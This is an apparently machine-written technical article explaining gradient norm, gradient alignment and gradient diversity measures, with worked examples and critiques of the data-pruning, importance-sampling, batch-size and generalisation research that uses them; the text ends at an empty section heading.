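# Gradient norm and gradient diversity as predictors of how useful training data is

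## Gradient norm and gradient diversity defined

Gradient norm measures how strongly a single training example pushes a machine-learning model's parameters, and gradient diversity measures how much the pushes from different examples differ. Researchers compute both to decide which examples to keep, which to repeat, and which of several datasets to train on, usually before the full training run. Both measurements are based on a short piece of calculus, and many of the disagreements about what they predict start with what that calculus leaves out.

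### Loss, gradient and training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image classifier has hundreds of thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the model is on an example. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. It is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Language models use the same loss, with the next word of a text as the label.

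The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. Together the entries form an arrow pointing in the direction of steepest increase, and a training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. With parameters θ, a training example z, and a learning rate η (a small number that scales the step), the step is

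θ_new = θ − η · g(z)

where g(z) is the per-example gradient, the gradient of the loss on z alone. In practice each step averages the per-example gradients of a small random batch, a procedure known as stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

*Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case, the last layer of a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. The layer receives a vector h, the model's internal summary of the input. If y is the label and p is the probability the model gives to it, the per-example gradient is −y(1 − p)h. Its length is the error, 1 − p, times the length of h. If their h vectors are equally long, an example with p = 0.2 has a gradient eight times as long as one with p = 0.9. A difficult example gives a large gradient, but so does a mislabelled one, because the formula uses the recorded label rather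 than the true one. Since p changes as the model learns, an example's gradient norm also depends on the model and on when in training it is measured.

### What one step does to the loss elsewhere

Suppose the model takes a step on z, and consider its loss on some other example, z′. For a small movement of the parameters, the change in that loss is approximately the dot product of g(z′) with the movement (multiply matching entries, then add up). The movement is −η · g(z), so

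loss on z′ before the step − loss on z′ after it ≈ η · g(z) · g(z′)

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this approximation to build a method for tracing which training examples shaped a given prediction. The formula drops a remainder of order η², which *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) treats as acceptable when steps are small. Pruthi's team trained a network of 240,000 parameters on handwritten digits and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978, though the network was small. The formula also assumes plain SGD. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before stepping, so the rescaled step has to replace g(z).

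A dot product is the length of one vector times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. So the effect of z on z′ depends on the size of each gradient and how well the two align. If the cosine is negative, training on z increases the loss on z′. Gradient norm, gradient alignment and gradient diversity each measure a different part of this effect.

### Norm: a ceiling on the effect

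A cosine never exceeds 1, so the effect of z on any z′ is at most η times the product of the two norms. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) prove a version of this bound in which removing an example from a batch changes the rate of loss reduction on z′ by at most a constant times the norm of that example's gradient. The constant depends on z′ but not on the removed example, so ranking examples by gradient norm also ranks them by this upper bound. They use this to justify GraNd, the gradient norm averaged over several training runs, and EL2N, which approximates GraNd with less computation.

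An example with a tiny gradient can't have much effect on anything in that step, but one with a huge gradient may help z′ a great deal, harm it, or have no effect because the two gradients are perpendicular. Paul and her co-authors acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that large gradients may cancel and leave the bound loose.

To first order, the only example that a large gradient always helps is the example itself. When z′ equals z, the formula gives η times the squared norm. Pruthi and colleagues used this "self-influence" to find wrong labels. They switched the labels on 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked every image by self-influence summed over saved checkpoints. More than 80% of the switched images were in the first 20% of the ranking. Another group interprets the same quantity as importance, and the one-step formula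 supports both interpretations.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models*, compared training passages with gradient size held constant. They took 2,000 passages of 256 tokens (word pieces) from the training data of GPT-2, a small language model. For each passage, they restored the same checkpoint, scaled the gradient to a standard length and took a single step. Then they measured the loss on ten target groups of related texts. The benefit still varied across passages, so the gradient's direction matters even when every step is the same length. The benefit generally rose with the passage's similarity in meaning to the target. The most similar 20% of passages supplied about a third of the positive improvement specific to the targets, and the remaining passages supplied the rest.

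### Alignment, when there is a target

If a researcher knows what the model is for and has some sample questions, it makes sense to use the formula as it stands, computing the gradient on those questions and preferring training examples whose gradients have a large dot product with it. However, a few outliers with very large gradients can dominate this ranking because their influence is overestimated. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) gives this overestimation as the reason for dividing the dot product by the gradients' lengths, which turns it into the cosine, or gradient alignment. But an example with a perfectly aligned but tiny gradient then gets the top score, even though training on it will barely change the model.

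### Spread, when there is none

The test example z′ is often unknown in advance. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, start from the one-step formula and argue that, if every z′ is equally likely, the training gradients should point in many directions so that some of them support whichever z′ comes up. They rightly present this as a hypothesis to test, because it does not follow from the formula. The total effect of a batch on z′ is the dot product of g(z′) with the *sum* of the training gradients. To first order, within one step, two batches with the same sum therefore have the same predicted effect, regardless of how spread out their individual gradients are.

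*Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) compares the average effect of training on each example in a group separately with the true effect of training on the group. The two differ because of the curvature of the loss. The effect of each separate step includes a curvature term that depends on that example's full gradient. The group's averaged step has a smaller curvature term where differences between the examples' gradients cancel. Jiao and Xiong prove that the gap is at most (βη²/2)σ², where β bounds the curvature, η is the step size, and σ² is the variance of the gradients within the group. In their experiments on two synthetic corpora, σ² and the measured gap had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63. The result concerns when individual scores mislead, and it doesn't show that a group with more varied gradients is better to train on.

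### Four ways to measure spread

*Gradient Diversity* (Yin, Pananjady and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the gradient diversity ratio of n per-example gradients as the sum of their squared norms divided by the squared norm of their sum. The ratio is 1/n if the gradients are identical and 1 if they are mutually perpendicular. It has no upper limit, because gradients that oppose one another shrink the denominator. The paper uses the ratio to study batch size in SGD rather than to choose data, and finds that adding examples to a batch stops being worthwhile at a size of roughly n times the ratio.

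Mean pairwise cosine is the average gradient alignment over all pairs of examples. Low values mean high diversity. It ignores norms entirely.

Within-group gradient variance, the σ² in Jiao and Xiong's bound, is the average squared distance between each gradient and the group's mean gradient. Dividing the variance by the squared norm of the mean gradient gives n times the ratio, minus 1. Doubling every gradient quadruples the variance but does not change the ratio.

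The last measure is an entropy. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed it from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population gives an effective number of species. Applied to gradients, the recipe is:

1. Scale every gradient to length 1.
2. Fill an n-by-n table with the cosines of all pairs, and divide by n.
3. Take the table's eigenvalues λ. They are non-negative and add up to 1, and each is the share of the data that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions.
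4. Compute exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The result ranges from 1, when all the gradients point in the same direction, to n, when they are all perpendicular. Jung and colleagues' G-Vendi score is this quantity computed on gradients from a small proxy model. Friedman and Dieng prefer the entropy score to average pairwise similarity because the average becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. For equal-sized groups of identical items, with no similarity between groups, going from 50 groups to 100 lowers the average similarity only from about 0.02 to 0.01, while the entropy score doubles.

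A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a model has two parameters and three examples have gradients (3,0), (3,0) and (0,1). The norms are 3, 3 and 1. The squared norms sum to 19. The gradients sum to (6,1), which has squared norm 37, so the ratio is 19/37. Of the three pairs, one has cosine 1 and two have cosine 0, so the mean cosine is 1/3. The mean gradient is (2, 1/3), and the variance about it is 20/9. For the entropy score, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give about 1.89, close to 2, the number of distinct gradient directions. The table also covers the case where the third gradient grows to (0,3), and a second dataset with only two gradients, g and −g.

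| Measure | (3,0), (3,0), (0,1) | (3,0), (3,0), (0,3) | g, −g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient diversity ratio | 0.51 | 0.60 | infinite |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Within-group variance | 2.22 | 4 | squared norm of g |
| Entropy score | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1 |

Lengthening one gradient raises the ratio and the variance without adding a new direction. The measures give conflicting results for the opposite pair. By the ratio it is as diverse as data can be, and its mean cosine is the lowest possible. The entropy score gives it 1, the minimum, the same as for two copies of one example, because the eigenvalues record the line along which a gradient lies but not its sign. Which result is better depends on the use. In a batch the two gradients cancel and the average step is zero, while for coverage they occupy one line between them. The total alone does not show this cancellation. As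 *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) observes, an estimated group effect near zero can come from uniformly weak contributions or from large ones that cancel.

Papers use these names inconsistently. In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), "gradient diversity" is the root-mean-square difference between pairs of gradients, which in a large dataset is about 1.4 times the square root of the within-group variance. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, report a "G-Vendi" that is the entropy without the exponential, so their values are not comparable with Jung's, though the rankings would agree. Names are also inconsistent for diversity measured on text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, collected 21 such measures and found different computations sharing a name, as well as a single computation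 with several names. They then separately varied the number of categories in a dataset, the evenness of their sizes, and the distance between them, and no measure responded to only one of the three. They did not test gradient measures, but there is little reason to expect those to be named more consistently or to separate the three properties better.

### What "useful" means

The claim that a score finds useful data can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

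The narrowest sense of "useful" is faster loss reduction, meaning that the model reaches a given training loss in fewer steps. The one-step formula and Yin's batch-size result both concern this sense, as does importance sampling, which draws some examples more often than others. Data can be useful in this sense without making the finished model any better on new data.

A second meaning is accuracy after retraining on a subset, the subject of data pruning. Paul and colleagues use what is now the usual procedure. They score every example, averaging over ten training runs, discard the lowest-scoring part, and train fresh networks from new random starting points on the rest. They then compare test accuracy with that of training on all the data and on a random subset of the same size. Du and colleagues sort the aims of pruning methods into difficulty, diversity and relevance to a target, which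 is close to the division between norm, spread and alignment. None of the three was best in every setting. Relevance did best when the test data differed substantially from the training data, and difficulty worked well when the budget allowed much of the data to be kept.

A random subset is a hard baseline to beat. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets, keeping between 1% and 75% of the data by each of five difficulty scores. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. To see why, they grouped the training data into clusters and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters departed from that of the full set. Random subsets always stayed closest to the full mix without any effort to preserve it, and accuracy tended to be lower the further a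 subset departed from it.

Usefulness can also mean needing fewer examples to reach a given accuracy. Claims of this kind are nearly worthless without a random baseline, because many datasets are redundant and any method of shrinking them will look good. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training on the 15,607 reasoning examples with the best-structured traces scored 69.5, the same as training on all 62,562. The same number of examples drawn at random scored 69.0, so the fourfold saving owed little to selection.

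The fourth meaning applies to whole datasets, where the most useful dataset is the one that produces the best model. Comparing datasets instead of individual examples can reverse how a score is interpreted. Paul and her co-authors treat a larger gradient norm as a sign that an example is more important. Panigrahi and colleagues compare sets of answers written by different teacher models to train a smaller student model, and they prefer teachers whose answers give a low mean squared gradient norm. They reason that gradients shrink near an optimum, so a low norm suggests the student is closer to one.

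Studies of this last kind usually report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the sizes of the gaps. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If a score ranks four datasets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the accuracies of the trained models rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. A high correlation does not measure how much accuracy improves with the better-ranked dataset. It also does not establish what causes the improvement, since, as Su and colleagues point out, a diversity measure may track performance because it also reflects some other property. Jung and colleagues try to rule out two such properties, size and quality, by drawing their 300 datasets from common synthetic pools and comparing only datasets of equal size.

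## Theory of learning speed

The most exact results about gradient norm and gradient diversity use the narrowest sense of "useful", faster loss reduction. They assume a fixed training set and describe only how quickly SGD can fit it. One result relates how often to draw each example to gradient norm. Another shows that the number of examples worth processing at once depends on the gradient diversity ratio. Both follow from the noise in a randomly drawn gradient.

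### Noise in a training step

Let a training set have n examples with gradients g₁ to gₙ, and let ḡ be their mean. Computing ḡ takes n gradients, so SGD steps along the gradient of one randomly drawn example instead. That gradient equals ḡ on average but may be far from it on any one draw. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, measure progress as the expected fall in the squared distance between the parameters θ and the best parameters θ*. For one step this works out as

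expected progress = 2η (θ − θ*) · ḡ − η²‖ḡ‖² − η²V

where V is the variance, the average squared distance between the gradient used and ḡ. The first two terms are the progress of a step along ḡ itself. Only V depends on how the examples are sampled, so for a given step size, less variance means more progress.

*Stochastic Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Zhang, 2014) turns this into a guarantee for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. The average gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss is at most a term that depends on the starting point plus a weighted sum of the variances at each step. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (Alain, Lamb and colleagues, 2015) warns that convex results applied to neural networks have "to be used with fingers crossed".

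### Sampling in proportion to gradient norm

Importance sampling draws example i with probability pᵢ and multiplies its gradient gᵢ by 1/(npᵢ), so that examples drawn more often don't get extra weight in the average step. The average step is then Σ pᵢ · gᵢ/(npᵢ) = ḡ, so the reweighted gradient is an unbiased estimate of the mean gradient ḡ.

The variance V is the average squared length of the reweighted gradient (its second moment) minus ‖ḡ‖². Since ḡ is fixed, the best probabilities are those that minimise the second moment. Alain and colleagues find them by first showing that the average length of the reweighted gradient, Σ pᵢ · ‖gᵢ‖/(npᵢ), is the mean gradient norm whatever the probabilities are. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the second moment is at least the squared mean norm. The two are equal exactly when every reweighted gradient has the same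 length, which happens when pᵢ is proportional to ‖gᵢ‖.

With uniform sampling, the second moment is the mean of the squared norms. Subtracting the square of the mean norm gives the saving, which is the variance of the norms across examples. Needell, Srebro and Ward (2013), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm*, had already found this saving for upper bounds on the norms.

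If four examples have gradient norms 1, 1, 1 and 9, uniform sampling gives a second moment of (1 + 1 + 1 + 81)/4 = 21. The mean norm is 3, so sampling by norm gives 3² = 9. The difference, 12, is the variance of the four norms.

| | Each example with norm 1 | The example with norm 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a draw | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| Weight when drawn | 3 | 1/3 |
| Length of the reweighted gradient | 3 | 3 |
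| Probability × weight | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The sampler draws the fourth example nine times as often as any other but gives it one ninth of the weight, so each example still contributes a quarter of its gradient to the average step (last row of the table). The average step is therefore the same as under uniform sampling, and only the noise changes.

The theorem does not justify deleting examples with small gradients. At the minimum of the training loss the gradients sum to zero, so three gradients of norm 3 pointing one way can balance one of norm 9 pointing the other way. Deleting the three examples with smaller gradients means that point is no longer a minimum, and training moves the model toward fitting the fourth example alone. The theorem also requires every example with a non-zero gradient to have a sampling probability above zero, which rules out deleting any of them. Zhao and Zhang say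 that their goal is to reduce training time and that the method does not reduce the number of labels needed.

The rule also favours mislabelled examples, since they too can have large gradients. Alain and colleagues trained a network on about 600,000 images of house numbers, 50 times with importance sampling and 50 times with plain SGD. Importance sampling reduced the training loss faster but did not improve accuracy. Its final test error was 7.56%, against 7.54% for plain SGD.

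Changing the examples' weights changes the training objective. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) describes an algorithm that uses importance sampling to minimise a soft version of the maximum loss, which emphasises badly fitted examples more than the ordinary average does. This objective may be sensible, but the variance theorem does not justify it.

### Too much weighting

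A sampler can also easily favor large gradients too strongly. If the sampler in the example above uses the *squared* norms, the probabilities become 1/84 for each small gradient and 81/84 for the large one, and the second moment is 21 again. For any set of norms, sampling in proportion to their squares is exactly as noisy as sampling uniformly, and using a higher power is noisier whenever the norms differ.

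Needell and colleagues make a related point about linear models, where a bound on the gradient norm grows with the length of the input and the curvature of the loss grows with the square of that length. Sampling based on curvature leaves the gradient-noise term the same as under uniform sampling, but it improves the term that governs how fast SGD approaches the minimum when there is little noise. The paper illustrates this with N + 1 examples and two parameters. Only one example depends on the first parameter, and its loss curves N times as sharply as the others. Uniform sampling takes N + 1 draws on average to reach that example, while sampling by curvature takes two because it gives the example half of all draws.

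Rarely drawn examples cause trouble because their weights are large. If an example has a very low score but a sizeable gradient at the minimum, it is seldom picked but produces a huge step when it is. Needell's team therefore recommend an equal mixture of weighted and uniform sampling, which keeps every example's weight at or below 2 and at most doubles the leftover noise at the minimum. Alain and colleagues used a similar safeguard, adding a constant to every norm, and found that the larger of their two constants removed part of the benefit.

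### The last-layer bound

The optimal rule is impractical to apply exactly, because it requires n gradient norms to choose one example, and the norms change after every step. Zhao and Zhang replace the norms with fixed upper bounds, which work for simple models. Alain's team used separate machines to keep recomputing the norms while one machine trained using slightly outdated values. Outdated norms do not bias the average step, because the weights correct for the sampling probabilities. They only add variance, which in these experiments generally stayed between the levels for ideal and uniform sampling.

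Katharopoulos and Fleuret found a cheaper way. In a network of stacked layers, an example's gradient for one layer combines the layer's input with an error signal that travels back from the output. Its norm is therefore at most a product of three factors:

‖gradient for the layer‖ ≤ ‖layer's input‖ × ‖backward map to the layer‖ × ‖e‖

The backward map is the matrix that carries the error signal from the output to that layer. The vector e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's raw outputs, before the network converts them into probabilities. Katharopoulos and Fleuret replace the product of the first two factors with its largest value over all layers and examples. That value is the same for every example, so it cancels when the sampler turns scores into sampling probabilities, and only the length of e remains. Computing this length takes only one forward pass, which makes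 it more than ten times faster than computing the per-example gradient norms.

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, e is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label vector, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Paul et al. later averaged the length of this vector over training runs to get EL2N.

Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let e be these probabilities minus the one-hot label. If the first class is correct, e is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with length 0.37. If the third is correct, e is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), with length 1.16, about three times as long. The loss is 0.36 when the first class is correct and 2.30 when the third is, more than six times as large. The length of e never exceeds √2, while the loss has no upper limit, so a sampler that uses the loss can easily sample hard examples too often.

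The upper bound ranks examples accurately only if the two discarded factors vary little from one example to the next. Katharopoulos and Fleuret argue that they do, because common ways of initialising and normalising networks even out the signals inside them. They tested this on a residual network (a standard image classifier) trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Every 3,000 updates, they took 1,024 images and compared sampling probabilities based on the true gradient norm, the bound and the loss. Over 16,384 points, the summed squared error relative to the true-norm probabilities was 0.002 for the bound and 0.017 for the loss. The loss tracked the norm only where gradients were very small, and sampling the highest-loss images increased the variance, especially early in training. This is good evidence for normalised image classifiers, but the discarded factors may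 vary more in other kinds of model.

Scoring examples speeds up training only if the benefit outweighs the extra computation. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method draws a large batch of B examples uniformly, scores them all and then trains on b of them, sampled by score. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the total is equivalent to B + 3b forward passes. The benefit is at least that of multiplying the batch size by the mean squared norm divided by the squared mean norm. For norms of 1, 1, 1 and 9, this factor is 21/9, or about 2.3. With the paper's CIFAR settings of B = 640 and b = 128, a gain is guaranteed only if the factor is above 2.7, so even these uneven norms would not be enough. At the start of training, the norms are nearly equal and sampling by score has almost no benefit. The algorithm therefore samples uniformly until the estimated factor passes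 a threshold. Katharopoulos and Fleuret report that this gives lower training loss than uniform sampling within a fixed time.

### Batch size and the gradient diversity ratio

Combining several gradients in each step also reduces noise. Different processors can compute them at the same time, so a batch of 100 may take little longer than a single example. The drawback is that all 100 gradients are computed with the same parameters, whereas training on one example at a time would have updated the model 99 times before computing the last one.

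Yin and colleagues work out how much this matters. Let D be n times the gradient diversity ratio, which is also the mean squared gradient norm, M², divided by ‖ḡ‖². For a step along the sum of B randomly drawn gradients,

expected progress = B × [2η (θ − θ*) · ḡ − η²M² (1 + (B − 1)/D)]

With B = 1 the last fraction disappears, leaving the progress of ordinary SGD. A larger batch makes B times that progress, minus a penalty that depends on (B − 1)/D. The penalty arises because the gradients' random differences partly cancel in the sum, but the part they share adds up B times and makes the step overshoot. Ordinary SGD avoids this by recomputing the gradient after each small step.

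The resulting theorem covers batches of B examples, where B is at most 1 + δD and δ is a tolerance the user chooses. If one-at-a-time SGD gets within ε of the optimum after T gradient computations, batch training with the same step size gets within (1 + δ/2)ε after the same number of computations, but in T/B steps. For example, if a dataset of 50,000 examples has a ratio of 0.01, then D is 500. With δ = 1, batches of 501 cut the number of sequential steps by a factor of 501, while the error bound grows by half. The theorem holds for convex losses and for several kinds of non-convex loss, although in the general non-convex case it guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. The batch size must also stay within the limit at every parameter setting the training run might reach.

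When all n gradients are identical, D is 1, so even a batch of two has δ = 1. The second gradient repeats the first, and a longer step would have had the same effect. If the gradients are mutually perpendicular, D is n, so a batch can be as large as the dataset with δ below 1. Between these extremes, Yin's team consider data where each example affects only a few parameters. If no example shares parameters with more than ρ others, D is at least n/(ρ + 1). They also construct a convex problem where exceeding the limit increases the error in proportion to 1 + δ. This means no better guarantee is possible for all problems, though particular problems may tolerate larger batches.

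Their experiment is less convincing than their proof. They took a random fraction 1/r of CIFAR-10, copied it r times to restore the original size, and compared training loss at batch sizes 16 and 512. As r grew, the larger batch did increasingly worse than the smaller one on a logistic regression and two neural networks, even with step sizes tuned for each batch size. They attribute this to lower gradient diversity. But copying every example the same number of times changes neither M² nor ḡ, so D is the same as for the smaller sample. Any fall in D must come from having fewer distinct images, and it will be slight unless D is already close to the number of distinct images.

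### The gradient noise scale

The gradient diversity ratio and the within-group variance, written V here, are related by

n × gradient diversity ratio = 1 + V/‖ḡ‖²

The fraction on the right is the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues introduced in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) to predict useful batch sizes. Yin's gradient diversity and the gradient noise scale are therefore the same measurement, apart from the 1.

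This identity makes it easier to see what high diversity buys. If the trainer picks the best step size for each batch size, the progress formula reduces to B/(B + noise scale), as a share of the progress from a step along the exact mean gradient:

| Noise scale | Batch of 1 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |

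Increasing the batch size from 1 example to 100 does not increase progress per step when the noise scale is 0, but increases it 91-fold when the noise scale is 1,000. Processing examples in parallel therefore helps more when gradients are diverse. However, progress at any given batch size falls as the noise scale rises, so if the mean gradient is the same, a single example from a more diverse dataset moves the model less far toward the optimum. High diversity lets a trainer add processors without wasting them, but it does not make each example more informative.

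In the same paper, Yin's team also prove that adding random noise to every gradient never lowers D if D starts at or below n, and they note that such noise may slow convergence. This supports the same reading, because a property that can rise when pure noise is added can't measure how much there is to learn from the data.

The ratio D also mixes differences in length with differences in direction. If the four gradients with norms 1, 1, 1 and 9 all point the same way, ‖ḡ‖² is 9 and D is 21/9, so the noise scale is 1.3 even though the gradients don't differ in direction. Sampling by norm reduces the second moment to 9 and the noise scale to 0. If the four gradients are perpendicular, ‖ḡ‖² is 5.25 and D is 4, and sampling by norm lowers D only to 1.7. Importance sampling removes the noise due to unequal norms, but reducing the rest requires larger batches.

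### DiveBatch

*DIVEBATCH* (Chen, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) uses the theorem to set the batch size during training. After each pass through the data, it estimates the gradient diversity ratio and sets the next batch size to δ times n times the ratio, up to a maximum. To avoid an extra pass, it sums the gradients computed during training, although the parameters change between batches.

The DiveBatch experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), with five runs per setting. DiveBatch started with batches of 128 or 256 and could increase them to 2,048. The baselines were SGD with a fixed small batch, SGD with a fixed batch of 2,048, and AdaBatch, which doubles the batch size every 20 passes through the data regardless of the gradients. Each cell gives the final validation accuracy and the time taken to come within 1% of it.

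| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, small batch | 95.5%, 3,189 s | 74.9%, 2,808 s | 55.5%, 9,703 s |
| SGD, batch of 2,048 | 92.5%, 1,557 s | 67.6%, 1,098 s | 31.1%, 11,069 s |
| AdaBatch | 94.9%, 1,361 s | 73.0%, 1,263 s | 53.7%, 7,146 s |
| DiveBatch | 93.8%, 638 s | 71.8%, 1,192 s | 51.7%, 6,478 s |

Chen and colleagues describe DiveBatch as 1.06 to 5 times faster than small-batch SGD and AdaBatch. But they measure each method's time against its own final accuracy, and DiveBatch's final accuracy is lower than that of both other methods on all three datasets. The speed-ups are therefore partly due to DiveBatch having a lower accuracy to reach.

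These runs also depart from the theorem, which applies a constant step size to the *sum* of the gradients. DiveBatch averages them, so its learning rate would have to grow with the batch size to match the theorem. It did not, so each example contributed less to a step as the batches grew, much as it would under a decaying learning rate. That probably explains why DiveBatch was ahead early on, with 92.2% on CIFAR-10 a quarter of the way through training, against 85.1% for small-batch SGD.

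An appendix reports runs in which the learning rate did grow with the batch. DiveBatch lost its early lead, reaching 72.5% after a quarter of training. Its final accuracy came closer to small-batch SGD's on CIFAR-10 (94.6% against 95.5%) and matched it on Tiny ImageNet (55.6% against 55.5%), roughly as the theorem predicts, but remained more than three points lower on CIFAR-100. AdaBatch did as well or better without measuring diversity, with 95.1% on CIFAR-10, 55.6% on Tiny ImageNet and 73.6% on CIFAR-100, though it took two and a half times as long on CIFAR-10.

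It is therefore unclear how much the diversity estimate contributed. Chen's team tuned δ for each dataset, and the values they chose differed by a factor of ten. In a synthetic convex problem, the best δ was so large that the batch size jumped to its maximum within a few passes, after which the ratio no longer mattered. In a synthetic non-convex problem, a version that computed the exact ratio after every pass increased the batch size more gradually and reached a lower validation loss than the version with the running estimate. This is the paper's best evidence that the ratio itself carries useful information about batch size. Even the running estimate uses a lot of memory, because it needs every per-example gradient. Peak memory on CIFAR-10 was 13.2 gigabytes, compared with 9.6 for SGD with a fixed batch size of 2,048 and 0.7 with a batch size of 128.

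## Theory of generalisation

Faster training does not guarantee better accuracy on new data, as Alain's team found with importance sampling. Theories of generalisation therefore focus on the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Several of them link the gap to gradients. In most of these, the gap is smaller when per-example gradients are similar, and in some it is smaller when the gradients are small. Other theoretical work calculates the test error of simple models trained on pruned data, where the examples most worth keeping are often those with the largest gradients. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can have a small gap and still have learned very little from its training set.

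### How much of a step carries over to new data

*Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studies the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR). A parameter's GSNR is the square of its mean gradient divided by the variance of its gradient across examples, so it is high when most examples push the parameter in the same direction.

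To see the link with generalisation, let G be the mean gradient over the whole population that the training set comes from, and let V be the variance of per-example gradients around G. The mean gradient of n training examples is G plus a sampling error, whose average squared length is V/n. For a small step along this mean gradient,

expected fall in training loss = η(‖G‖² + V/n)

expected fall in test loss = η‖G‖²

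Moving along the sampling error helps the training examples, because the error came from them. On new examples it is as likely to hurt as to help. Each step therefore widens the gap by ηV/n, and the share of the improvement that carries over to new data is

‖G‖² / (‖G‖² + V/n) = n / (n + noise scale)

Liu's team call this share the one-step generalisation ratio and write it in terms of the signal-to-noise ratios of individual parameters. The form on the right matches the earlier batch-size formula if the whole training set is treated as one batch drawn from the population. If the noise scale is 1,000, half the improvement carries over with 1,000 training examples and 90% with 9,000. Doubling the length of every gradient leaves this share unchanged but quadruples the growth of the gap.

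The derivation assumes very small steps and that average gradients on the training and test sets follow the same distribution. The second assumption holds exactly only before training, while the parameters are still independent of the training set. It becomes less accurate as the model overfits, which is when the gap matters most. Liu and colleagues checked the formula with small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, varying the network width, the number of training examples (1,000 to 15,000) and the rate of random labels (up to 50%). Early in training, the measured share was close to the predicted one. Later the two differed more, though they stayed highly correlated. On CIFAR-10, the agreement was weaker from the start.

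The signal-to-noise ratio also depends on the network and its training, not only on the data. In networks trained on CIFAR images, it rose early in training with real labels but stayed low with random ones. In a two-layer network trained on synthetic data, the second layer's ratio rose when both layers could learn. When Liu's team froze the first layer, so that the network could not learn new features, the ratio fell and stayed low.

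### Coherence and stiffness

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) uses agreement between examples' gradients to explain why networks that can memorise random labels still learn general patterns from real data. Suppose two examples' gradients each have two perpendicular parts of equal length, one unique to the example and one common to both. When the gradients are added, the common part counts twice, so the step is twice as long in that direction as in either unique direction. Removing one example halves the common part but eliminates that example's unique part. What the model learns along common directions therefore depends less on any single example.

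The same reasoning predicts faster learning on coherent data. If m gradients have equal norms, the squared norm of their sum is m² times that of a single gradient when they all point in the same direction, but only m times when they are mutually perpendicular. The argument assumes that similar examples have similar gradients. Because the examples that count as similar change with the parameters, Chatterjee considers a direct test difficult and instead changes the data to see whether the predictions hold.

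In the main test, Chatterjee shuffled the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the MNIST training images. The network eventually fitted every training set perfectly, but it took longer with more shuffling, and it learned the correctly labelled images before the others. Under the theory, the average correctly labelled image should also contribute more to the fall in loss during the first ten steps than the average shuffled one. Chatterjee describes the evidence for this as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

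Mislabelled examples have large gradients that align poorly with those of other examples, so they score high on gradient norm but low on coherence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) develops the hypothesis into a fuller theory, in which coherence makes models depend little on any one example. But when Chatterjee and Zielinski tracked alignment through training, they concluded that its connection with generalisation "is complicated" (quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, 2022).

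*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) measures how a small step on one example changes the loss on another. To first order, this is the dot product in the one-step formula. The paper reports the average sign of this dot product or the average cosine between the two gradients, which is gradient alignment. Alignment between training and validation examples is directly relevant to generalisation because it measures how far an improvement on one set transfers to the other. In the paper's image classifiers, a step on one image at first helped only images of the same class. Alignment between classes then grew as the network learned. Once overfitting began, alignment fell towards zero, even within a class.

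These observations about trained networks do not show that aligned data cause better generalisation. Low alignment late in training may only mean that the model has already learned what the examples have in common. The choice of measure also matters. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) points out that the gradient diversity ratio is most sensitive to pairs of gradients in nearly opposite directions, which are rare in high-dimensional spaces.

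### Stability bounds

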